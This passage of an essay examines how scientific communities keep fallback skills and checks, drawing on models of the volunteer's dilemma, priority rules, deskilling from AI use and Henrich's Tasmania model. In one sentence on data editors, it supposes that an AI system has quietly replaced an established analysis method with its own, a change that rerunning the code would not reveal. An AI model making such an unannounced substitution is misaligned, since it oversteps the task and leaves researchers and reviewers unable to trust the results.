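Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed Hutchins's book in the same symposium, thought its main point also applied to research. Historians and sociologists had already described discovery as the work of whole groups and their instruments, so one scientist can no more claim sole credit for a discovery than one sailor on the Palau can for working out the ship's position.

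Laboratories, however, lack much of what helped the Palau. Scientists in a joint project often come from different fields and have never done one another's jobs. A statistician, for example, doesn't usually start out as a technician in the laboratory that produces the data. Team members may also work in separate buildings or countries and exchange only finished files, so they can't overhear one another's mistakes. Ships face a similar problem as their operators move ashore. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* warns that fragmented workflows can isolate operators.

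A group with little overlap in skills depends more on its transactive memory, the members' shared knowledge of who knows what, to work out whom to call in an emergency. Of the 16 mariners in *Batten the Hatches*, 10 wanted extra people, either technical experts or more members of the navigation team. Navigation teams can cope with frequent replacements, probably in part because members can infer what a person can do from that person's post. In a research group, the only person who understands the calibration may be a postdoctoral researcher with the same job title as everyone else. When that researcher leaves, the group loses the skill, and some members may still believe they have someone to ask.

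AI agents are now joining such teams. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a human worked with an AI agent called Team Lead and several more specialized agents. The human contributed less than 1% of the communication, measured in tokens (the small units of text that language models process), and Team Lead contributed 74–86%. But the human wrote 58–72% of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, and 52–74% of the questions. An AI agent's audit also counted ideas that came up in other messages, and by that count the human proposed only 20–21% of the ideas and Team Lead 49–57%.

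The human's role is a little like that of a Navy evaluator on a ship, though more active. These evaluators are qualified in the work they watch, but the figures here don't show whether the human could have carried on if the agents had stopped halfway through an experiment. Token counts are a poor measure of how much work that would have been, since a person working alone might not have needed much of what the agents wrote to one another. The human's ability to carry on would have depended mostly on whether they had run such experiments before.

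### Minutes or months

Suppose the tool with 1,000 users fails for everyone on the same morning. Even if the 20 specialists are all on different teams, 180 of the 200 teams have nobody who can do the task unaided. If each specialist can help one other team resume work per day, the last teams wait nine days. Most teams that are writing papers could wait that long. But a team that needs an answer in ten minutes can't get help in time from another team's specialist, however skilled.

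The minimum of 200 specialists for 200 teams assumes that somebody assigns one to each team. If fallback competence were distributed at random, about 450 of the 1,000 users would need it for 95% of the teams to have at least one competent member. That is far more than the 200 the community view requires, but less than half of the 1,000 the individual view requires.

Distance can be a problem even when a specialist answers at once. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied how people solved problems with new factory equipment and found that different places offered different clues, ideas and resources. A specialist on the telephone may never hear about an odd noise that would explain the fault, while the people beside the machine may lack the test equipment or knowledge to make sense of it. Today a specialist can often log in to a distant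 instrument, which helps if its data contain the clue.

Keeping the work going can also be more urgent than repairing the tool. When navigation equipment failed, the mariners in *Batten the Hatches* put the ship's safety first, turning to spare satellite receivers, isolated electronic systems and manual methods before trying to find the fault. Similarly, a research team may need someone on the spot who can take a reading by hand, while the manufacturer can work out later why the instrument failed.

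A distant specialist can still help a team prepare. In 2022 the crew of the USS Essex navigated home by the stars, with help from an instructor who taught celestial navigation at a Navy school in Rhode Island. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, the instructor wanted to prove that the Navy had navigators who could work without complicated electronics. He thought the voyage had shown there was at least one, Lieutenant Commander Stanton, and bet that there were a few more. A few might be enough if only some members of a community need fallback competence, but they would be little help to a crew that lost its electronics with none of them aboard.

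Most scientific work is much less urgent than navigation. When a statistics package fails, the data stay on the disk and the analysis can wait. Most literature searches, simulations and drafts can wait too. For this kind of work, the argument from time gives no reason to keep fallback competence in every team.

The exceptions are tasks that can't be postponed. An exploding star fades, cells in a dish die, and a patient in a trial may need a decision about the next dose today. Researchers who use a large X-ray source or telescope often have it for only a few days, and may wait months for another turn. Sometimes a single project contains both kinds of task. The eclipse that Eddington's expedition photographed in May 1919 was total for about five minutes, so the observers had to be able to fix any trouble at the telescope themselves. They then had until November to measure the plates and announce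 a result, long enough to write to anyone in the world for help.

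## Why checks go undone when many people could do them

When work can wait, a community has time to check it, but somebody still has to do the checking. The 20 specialists mostly don't check results in their routine work, and only partly because they are busy. A scientist who sensibly considers the rewards and what colleagues are likely to do may skip a check that would benefit everyone.

### Work that nobody would choose alone

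Kitcher put the story of the chemists and their molecule into mathematical form. The chemists can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Each method's chance of success grows with the number of chemists using it, n, but each extra chemist adds less than the one before:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly its chance of success rises with effort. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed.

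Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building, and k is 0.2 for both. A chemist working alone has an 11% chance of success with X-rays and a 5% chance with models. If all 20 therefore choose X-rays, their joint chance is 59%. Kitcher's formula for the best split, with N chemists in all, is

number using X-rays = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

This gives 11.7, so 12 chemists should use X-rays and 8 should build models. Their joint chance is then 78.5%. The last eight chemists would add only about 4 percentage points to the X-ray work, but they add 24 by building models.

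Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize, and a chemist who switched to building models would have a 5.4% chance. Chemists keep switching until 15 use X-rays and 5 build models, when nobody can gain by switching. The community then has a 76% chance of finding the structure, which is almost as good as with the best possible split and much better than if every chemist picked the more promising method.

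This works less well for methods that need a critical mass of people. In another version of the model, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off once a method has enough workers. Suppose 100 chemists all use X-rays, and each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential. With the same values of p, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models alone would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves. If ten left together, each would have 1.5%. Kitcher's remedy is to have a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

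The same reason can keep people from checking. The test that exposed problems in the fMRI packages took about 3 million analyses, so a researcher could not have done much of it in a free afternoon.

Even a check that one person can do may be a bad bet for that person. In the example of the 20 chemists, both methods might use the same software, with a 2% chance that it contains a fault that would spoil the answer. This would lower the community's chance of success from 76% to 74.5%. If one of the 15 X-ray chemists checked the software instead, and was sure to find and repair any fault, the chance would rise to 75.3%. The community would gain a little, but the checker would give up a 3.7% chance of the prize for a 2% chance of finding a fault. Even in the unlikely case that colleagues admired the discovery of a software fault as much as that of the molecule's structure, the chemist would do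 better to stay with the X-rays.

### Credit for coming first

Scientists usually compete for recognition, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. This priority rule can seem unfair, since someone who finishes a week late may have done equally good work. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains it as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule is especially suitable where a second success adds little to the first, as when a second group finds the structure of the same molecule.

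A check deliberately repeats earlier work, so how much it adds depends on how likely the original result was to be right. Suppose a repeat of an experiment succeeds 80% of the time if the original finding is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If the finding was already 95% likely to be true, a successful repeat raises that to 99.7%, which is hardly worth the trouble. But if it was 60% likely, a successful repeat raises that to 96%, which may be worth more than a new finding that is only 60% likely to be true.

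Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. Kitcher and Strevens view the rule favourably, but Romero argues that their view depends on strong, unstated assumptions about how well findings replicate, and that studies of science give reason to question those assumptions.

The rule rewards people who check tools even less. Someone who repeats a famous experiment and gets a different result may become known for it, but someone who spends a month checking a statistics package and finds nothing wrong has little to put in a job application, despite having helped everyone who uses the package. Rewarding people who find faults would help, but it would not reward the many checks that find none. Those checks matter too, because users cannot know in advance which tools are sound.

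### Careful people in careless groups

Checks can also go undone among scientists who care only about the truth. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study scientists who repeatedly choose which of several theories to test, then share their results with their closest colleagues. The results depend partly on luck, so a good theory may do badly at first. A method of choosing counts as good if the scientist's chance of working on the best theory approaches 100% in the long run. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that a method can be good for a scientist working alone but bad for a group whose members all use it.

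In one such method, a lone scientist in round n picks a theory at random with probability 1/n and otherwise works on whichever has done best so far. The random tests become rarer, with an average of about 6.5 between the second round and the thousandth. But their total grows without limit, so every theory is eventually tested enough to be judged fairly.

A scientist explores less when colleagues supply more of the evidence. When ten people share all their results, each one's probability of making a random test in round n falls to 1/n¹⁰. After the first round, the ten together will make an average of 0.01 random tests in total. If the best theory does badly in early tests by chance, they will probably never return to it.

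Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that exploring less isn't inherently unreasonable when one already has a lot of evidence. Similarly, each user of a shared tool can end up making fewer spot checks because colleagues have used it for years without complaint, and those colleagues have stopped checking for the same reason.

Conversely, a group can succeed even when its members might fail alone. Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory, tests it now and then, and otherwise works on the one that has done best. Such a scientist may get stuck on a bad theory when working alone, because they never try the others. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, the group finds the best one. Kitcher's historical example of useful stubbornness is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown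 that no force could move continents. A field might likewise benefit from a few people who keep testing a trusted package long after it stops seeming worth their while.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about claims to have found a real group that is rational although its members are not. Their doubt applies to the stubborn scientists but not to the ten who stopped exploring, because that group fails although each member behaves reasonably. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If every member uses a method that succeeds whatever their colleagues do, the group succeeds too. A habit of checking that doesn't weaken when other people check would therefore be safe, but each person would have to keep putting in the effort.

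### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described this problem as a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person does a job, but whoever does it ends up worse off than the others. He connects the game with diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for people being less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

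Suppose N people can check a tool. Checking takes effort worth c, and if anybody does it, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. They decide at the same time without consulting one another, and each checks with the same probability p. A person who checks always gets b − c, while a person who doesn't gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 people checks. On average, a person who doesn't check gets b × (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)).

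If checking paid better, everyone would do it, and each person would then prefer to leave it to the others. If not checking paid better, nobody would check, and each person would then prefer to do it. The only stable value of p makes the two choices equally good:

b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so each person checks with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody checks is (1 − p)^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of checking is a tenth of the benefit each person gets from it.

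| People able to check | Chance that each one checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 2.3 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.3 | just under 10% |

A person alone always checks, because nobody else will. As the group grows, each member becomes less willing to check, and the chance that nobody does rises toward c/b, which is 10% here. Training the other 980 users to the level of the 20 specialists would therefore make it slightly more likely that nobody checks the tool. Members also gain nothing from being in a large group, since each gets b − c on average, the same as if they did the check themselves every time.

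The risk that nobody does a check is fairly small when the check takes little effort. If the effort is worth half of what each person gains, the chance that nobody does it is 25% for two people and approaches 50% in a large group. If the effort outweighs what any one person gains, nobody does the check, even when the total benefit is huge. For example, a check might take two days and save each of 1,000 users half a day. It would save the community 500 days, but no user would have a selfish reason to do it, even if only that user could.

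The game has other stable outcomes, in which one person checks and the rest don't. These are better for the group, because somebody is certain to check and nobody repeats the work. But people who haven't talked to each other can't know which of them should check.

### What people do in the laboratory

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson similarly argued, in a passage quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups fall further short of providing enough of any shared good. The volunteer's dilemma gives a more exact prediction, which economists have tested with real money.

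In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game 20 times in groups of 2 to 12. Volunteering cost a quarter of what each player gained if somebody volunteered. People in larger groups volunteered less, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which contradicts it.

*Application*, a reanalysis of the same data, shows how both can be true. In its model, people usually choose the option that pays better but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options pay about the same. The fitted chance that a person volunteers falls from 67% in pairs to 20% in groups of 12, while the theory predicts a fall from 75% to 12%. If people decide independently at the fitted rates, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from about 11% in pairs to 7% in groups of 12. Under the theory, it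 would rise from 6% to 22%. The results for groups of 12 differ this much because each person's fitted chance of volunteering is eight percentage points higher than the theory predicts.

Even larger groups did better still. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) asked 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia to decide once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8.

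| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of €5 | Volunteers at a cost of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| about 100 | 21% | 18% |

In the largest group, the theory predicts that less than 1% of people will volunteer at the lower cost, and that half of such groups will have no volunteer. About a fifth actually volunteered, and every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so there is little evidence about whole groups of those sizes. Groups of three went without a volunteer most often, a third of the time at the lower cost and 59% of the time at the higher cost.

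These results weaken the argument that a field can have too many competent people. If scientists behave like the people in these experiments, a tool with 1,000 competent users will almost certainly get checked, probably far too often. In the low-cost group of about 100 people, about 22 each paid €5 when one payment would have been enough. The risk of no check at all looks greater in small groups, and often only a small group ever has the chance to catch an error in a single paper. Three co-authors, for example, may each assume that another has compared the table with the output.

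Volunteering in the experiments was also much simpler than checking a scientific result. Participants knew that somebody had to act, what it would cost them, and that it would work. A scientist usually doesn't know whether there is an error to find, and may look for days and miss it. Scientists also have no fixed deadline, so they can wait to see whether someone else will check. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer acted only at the last moment. When users of a shared tool wait for each other without a deadline, wrong results accumulate.

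### Giving the check to someone

The waiting ends if everybody knows whose job the check is. A small difference between people may settle this without a formal appointment. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), 252 students played a game in which a thief could take 50 units of money from each of two or five victims. Any victim could pay 25 units to get everyone's money back.

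When all victims faced the same cost, each of them paid 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five. As in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, the share of groups in which somebody paid did not fall. In other groups, acting still cost one victim 25 units but cost the others 35. The victim with the lower cost paid 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, and the others almost never did. In the last five rounds these rates were 90% and 84%, so the larger groups seem to have needed time to settle on the lower-cost victim. Groups with one lower-cost victim recovered the money more often than groups in which everyone faced the same cost.

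Specialists are in the position of that victim, because checking takes them less time than it takes anyone else. A community with one obvious specialist may therefore do better than one where everyone is equally competent, which supports the community view. With 20 specialists of similar skill, however, the same problem arises among the 20, and somebody has to choose which of them will check.

Przepiorka and Diekmann note that appointing someone also solves the dilemma, but requires an authority that the group accepts. Journals have that authority over the papers they publish. Some employ data editors, who obtain the authors' data and code before publication and run the code to see whether it produces the paper's numbers. Some also use statistical reviewers, who judge whether the design and analysis can support the conclusions. Editors then know that someone has looked, though experiments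 with planted errors show that reviewers can still miss a great deal.

The errors these people can catch depend on what the journal asks them to do. A data editor who reran the NMR scripts could have discovered their fault only by using a different operating system. Rerunning an fMRI package would have reproduced its false clusters, but a statistical reviewer who knew the weakness of loose thresholds could have objected to their use. If an AI system has replaced an established method with its own, the change is visible in the code, but a data editor who only runs the code and compares the numbers will not see it.

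Replication is harder to assign in this way, because it can take as long as the original study and no single journal is responsible for it. If Romero is right about the priority rule, urging all scientists to replicate more will have little effect while their careers depend on new findings. A field could instead pay some of its members to replicate studies, and judge their work by the quality of the tests, whether or not the original findings held up. Several funders might have to share the cost of testing a tool that many fields use, since each field gains only part of the benefit.

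### Whether others stop looking

Appointing a checker may lead everyone else to stop checking. When one student in the theft game could act more cheaply than the rest, the others stopped acting, although nobody had been appointed. Przepiorka and Diekmann also cite field experiments in which people helped less when they thought a competent bystander was present. In a separate experiment by Cramer and colleagues, nurses and students heard someone fall from a ladder. When another person was present, students were less likely to help, but trained nurses were as likely to help as people who were alone. If appointed checkers behave like the nurses and other users like the students, the checkers would still check but the other users would do so less often.

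In the theft game, one person's action was enough, so the others lost nothing by stopping. But an appointed checker can miss a fault, so a second check has some value. Suppose the appointed checker catches 70% of faults and another scientist could also catch 70%. The second check would take effort worth a tenth of what the scientist would gain by catching a fault the checker had missed. There is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the checker misses a fault and the scientist catches it. This is above 10%, so the second check is worth doing, and together the two catch 91%. If the appointed checker improves to 90%, that chance falls to 7%, so the scientist sensibly stops checking. The community then catches 90%, slightly less than before, although the scientist saves some time.

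The loss can be larger when many people relax at once. Without an appointed checker, the 20 specialists had an 86% chance of exposing a shared fault within 1,000 uses. Adding a checker who catches 70% of faults raises the chance to 96% if the specialists behave as before, and to 89% if they become half as likely to notice the fault in their own work. If they stop looking altogether, the chance falls to 70%, which is worse than having no appointed checker.

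Testing a tool cannot catch errors that arise only in a particular use of it, but users may become less careful about those errors too if all they know is that somebody checks the tool. A journal or developer can make this less likely by stating exactly what the checker did. Readers who learn that a data editor ran the code and reproduced the numbers in the tables know they still have to ask where the data came from and whether the method was right.

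## How a skill is lost when few people practise it

An appointed checker is useful only while they still know how to do the check. Specialists who have let a tool do the work for ten years may be out of practice, and those who retire without students leave no one trained to replace them. A field can therefore have enough specialists today and too few in twenty years, even if nobody decides to give the skill up.

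### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use such a system perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

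The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The drop had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, according to The Hospitalist.

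A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time, and Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 was a large one. As a result, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried or seen different patients. The fall was also very uneven, with the rate for the five female doctors dropping from 37.5% to 22.4% and the rate for the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest, which can happen by chance when unusually good results return to normal.

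Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered both rates.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which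 was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial can't settle this, because its results are uncertain enough to be compatible with a true fall to about 23% among experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors also had many more months of practice by the end, which could hide some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

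### Whether specialists who use the tool are still a reserve

The 20 specialists in the community of 1,000 use the tool for their own research, like everyone else. This is probably typical, since nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) said they use some form of AI every day.

If the specialists lost about a fifth of their detection rate, as the Polish doctors seemed to, each one's chance of catching an error in routine work would fall from 10% to just under 8%. Their combined chance of exposing a shared fault within 1,000 uses would fall from 86% to 79%. That is a real loss, about the same as losing four of the 20 specialists, but most of the reserve would remain.

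The ability to do a whole task unaided may be harder to keep than the ability to spot errors. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Automation may also weaken the ability to diagnose problems, which is much of what a field needs its specialists for. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research on aviation suggests that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but makes them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

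Specialists also have to learn new methods, and they may learn less when they use AI. In the programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with a Python library that none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years of experience. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write both programs in full. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them alone.

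The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who let it write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have asked better questions. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers, who completed more than twice as much with AI. But their median score on questions about the code they had just produced fell from 100% to 87.5%.

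Neither experiment shows that people lose what they already know, and some evidence suggests that experts can gain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which David Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI tool. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly. Yao also mentions call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than before they had it.

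So specialists who use the tool every day may still be a reserve of the skill, but a field can't assume that they are. Occasionally asking them to do the task without the tool would test this and give them practice.

### When learners copy the best

Even if every specialist keeps their skill for life, it will be lost unless someone learns it from them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modelled mathematically how a population can lose a skill that its members are still trying to pass on.

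Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short, because they can't see everything the expert does or misunderstand what they see. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by α. Learners also make different mistakes and try different things, so their results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally one surpasses the expert. The next generation then copies the best of these learners.

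Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its long tail on the high side. In this distribution the average is 0.577β above the most common result, so the average learner ends up at the expert's level minus α plus 0.577β. The best of N learners is above that average by β ln N, on average. To find how much the skill changes from one generation to the next, add the two together:

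change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose the expert has a skill of 100, α is 5 and β is 1. The average learner reaches 95.6. If there are 20 learners, the best will be about 3.0 higher, at 98.6, so the next generation starts with a slightly worse expert. If there are 200, the best will be about 5.3 above the average, at 100.9, and the skill improves.

The skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

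N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

When α/β is 5, N* is about 83. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α/β at 7, it is about 616.

| Learners | Change per generation if α/β = 5 | Change per generation if α/β = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.4β | −3.4β |
| 83 | 0 | −2.0β |
| 200 | +0.9β | −1.1β |
| 616 | +2.0β | 0 |
| 1,000 | +2.5β | +0.5β |

A population of 200 learners would therefore improve at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. The number of learners has to grow a lot to make a difference, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Multiplying it by ten adds only 2.3β per generation, whatever the starting number.

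N counts people who try to learn the skill, most of whom will never be very good at it, so the model doesn't imply that a field needs 83 or 616 specialists. A field with five experts may be safe if it has 200 students, but N is zero in a field with 83 experts and no students.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich wanted to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

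Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. Bone tools were in use in Tasmania at least 18,000 years ago, but became rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,000 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Tasmanians also seem to have stopped making fitted cold-weather clothing, which their ancestors had probably sewn with some of those tools. Henrich argues that isolation left too few learners to maintain the harder skills, while simpler ones, such as making stone tools, survived or even improved.

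Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. This looks like the most striking loss, since fish had apparently supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. But Henrich reports that the archaeologist Bassett argued the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that this would not explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

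A skill can also disappear because people no longer need it. The climate warmed after the ice age, so Tasmanians may have needed fewer fitted clothes and fewer bone tools to make them. The tools disappeared from the archaeological record, which doesn't show whether people tried to make them and failed.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the model works only under implausible conditions, above all that everyone copies the best person in the whole population. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people mostly learn from their parents and other relatives. Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the evidence, arguing that larger hunter-gatherer populations don't generally have more complex tools.

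Henrich and eight co-authors replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They said that people often learn the basics from their parents and then improve by copying someone more skilled, and that models with other learning rules still give larger populations an advantage. They also cited experiments that support the effect. Vaesen and colleagues answered in *The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings* that none of this showed that population size caused the changes in the archaeological record.

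The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Henrich's side has good reason to say that the number of learners can matter, but this doesn't show that it mattered in Tasmania. The general point is more useful for a question about scientists, though it needs a qualification.

### How many people each learner can watch

In Henrich's model, every learner can watch everyone else. Ryan Baldini (2015), in *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, separated population size from network size, the number of people each learner can copy. Baldini found that when networks are realistically small, population size usually has little effect on how skilled people are in the long run. Network size and copying error matter more. A larger population produces innovations faster, but this makes little difference unless innovations are very rare.

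Henrich's formula shows why contact matters in an extreme case. A field with 1,000 learners would improve at a skill with α/β of 5. If the same 1,000 were divided among 20 laboratories that never saw each other's work, each laboratory would have 50 learners, fewer than the critical 83. All 20 would get worse at the skill, even though the field would still have 1,000 learners.

Experiments on group size have produced conflicting results. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. The players learned from demonstrations how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, and could then learn from one another's results. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved their tools more often, and were more likely to keep making both tools.

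In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) asked 543 people to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Each person could examine the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The planes improved over the generations when people saw one person's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four, even though the larger sets contained better planes. An exploratory analysis suggested that people couldn't keep so many designs in mind and were worse at picking out the best ones to copy.

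All of these groups were much smaller than 83, so neither experiment tests Henrich's thresholds. A paper plane is also simple enough to improve by trial and error, which helped as much in this experiment as copying one other person. The results suggest that having more people to learn from helps when the task is hard to work out alone and learners can tell whose work is best.

### What is different for scientists

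Scientists have advantages that the people in Henrich's model lack. Teachers explain why a step matters, and textbooks describe it, so learners lose less of what the expert knows. If good teaching lowered α from 5 to 2 and left β at 1, the critical number of learners would fall from 83 to about four. A university can hire an expert from another country, which nobody in Tasmania could do after the land bridge disappeared. It can also pay a specialist to practise and teach a skill that few people use. Documents may help people recover a skill after its last practitioner has gone, though they rarely record all of it.

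If standard teaching also makes everyone's results more alike, however, β falls too. With α at 2 and β at 0.4, the ratio is still 5, so the critical number is still 83. With 20 learners, the skill would decline by about 0.6 per generation instead of 1.4, but it would keep declining unless someone found an improvement. A field that teaches a method from a single textbook might be in this position.

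Henrich's model also assumes that everyone is trying to learn the skill, so it leaves out the way a tool is most likely to destroy one. Scientists with a good tool have less reason to learn the skill it replaces, so the number of learners can fall almost to zero even in a field with thousands of members. For example, few statistics students today try to become fast at long division, although there are far more of them than there were a century ago.

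AI may also make it harder for learners to choose whom to copy. Yao points out that people who practise with AI and people who let it practise for them can produce the same polished work, so learners can no longer tell from the work who has the skill. A student might then pick a supervisor who publishes excellent analyses but could not do one alone. In Henrich's model, a skill survives because learners copy the most skilled person. If they copied someone at random instead, average skill would fall by α − 0.577β per generation, however many learners there were.

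It would therefore be a mistake to take 83 or 616 as a target for a scientific field. Nobody has measured α or β for fitting a model or calibrating a telescope. The formula is still useful for identifying vulnerable skills: those that are hard to copy, that few people are learning, and whose learners have little contact with people who do them well.

### Where new specialists come from

Most specialists start out in a larger group of students and junior researchers doing routine work, find that they are good at some part of it, and stay. If 20 specialists each work for 20 years and retire at different times, the field has to replace one each year. If one trainee in 50 becomes a specialist, the field needs 50 new trainees a year to keep 20 specialists.

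AI can take over this routine work, which also removes the training that comes with it, as with the junior jobs on a ship. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) and *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) both raise this problem for young researchers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and argues that if research tasks were handed entirely to AI, science would eventually stop producing experts, because much of what experts know comes from doing the work and has not been written down. It proposes that students run experiments and reproduce known results by hand, even where a model has already predicted the outcome accurately.

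A precedent from surgery gives some support to these arguments about what might happen. Yao cites research by Matthew Beane on surgical robots, which let an expert control the whole operation from a console. Trainees had less to do, the approved ways of learning no longer worked, and some trainees found other ways to practise.

Junior programmers already seem to ask their senior colleagues fewer questions. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, reports that in 12 of 13 accounts, questions about how to write something or which library to use no longer reached seniors, because AI answered them. Juniors still asked about the project's conventions and overall design. The change saves seniors time, but it also removes many of their chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

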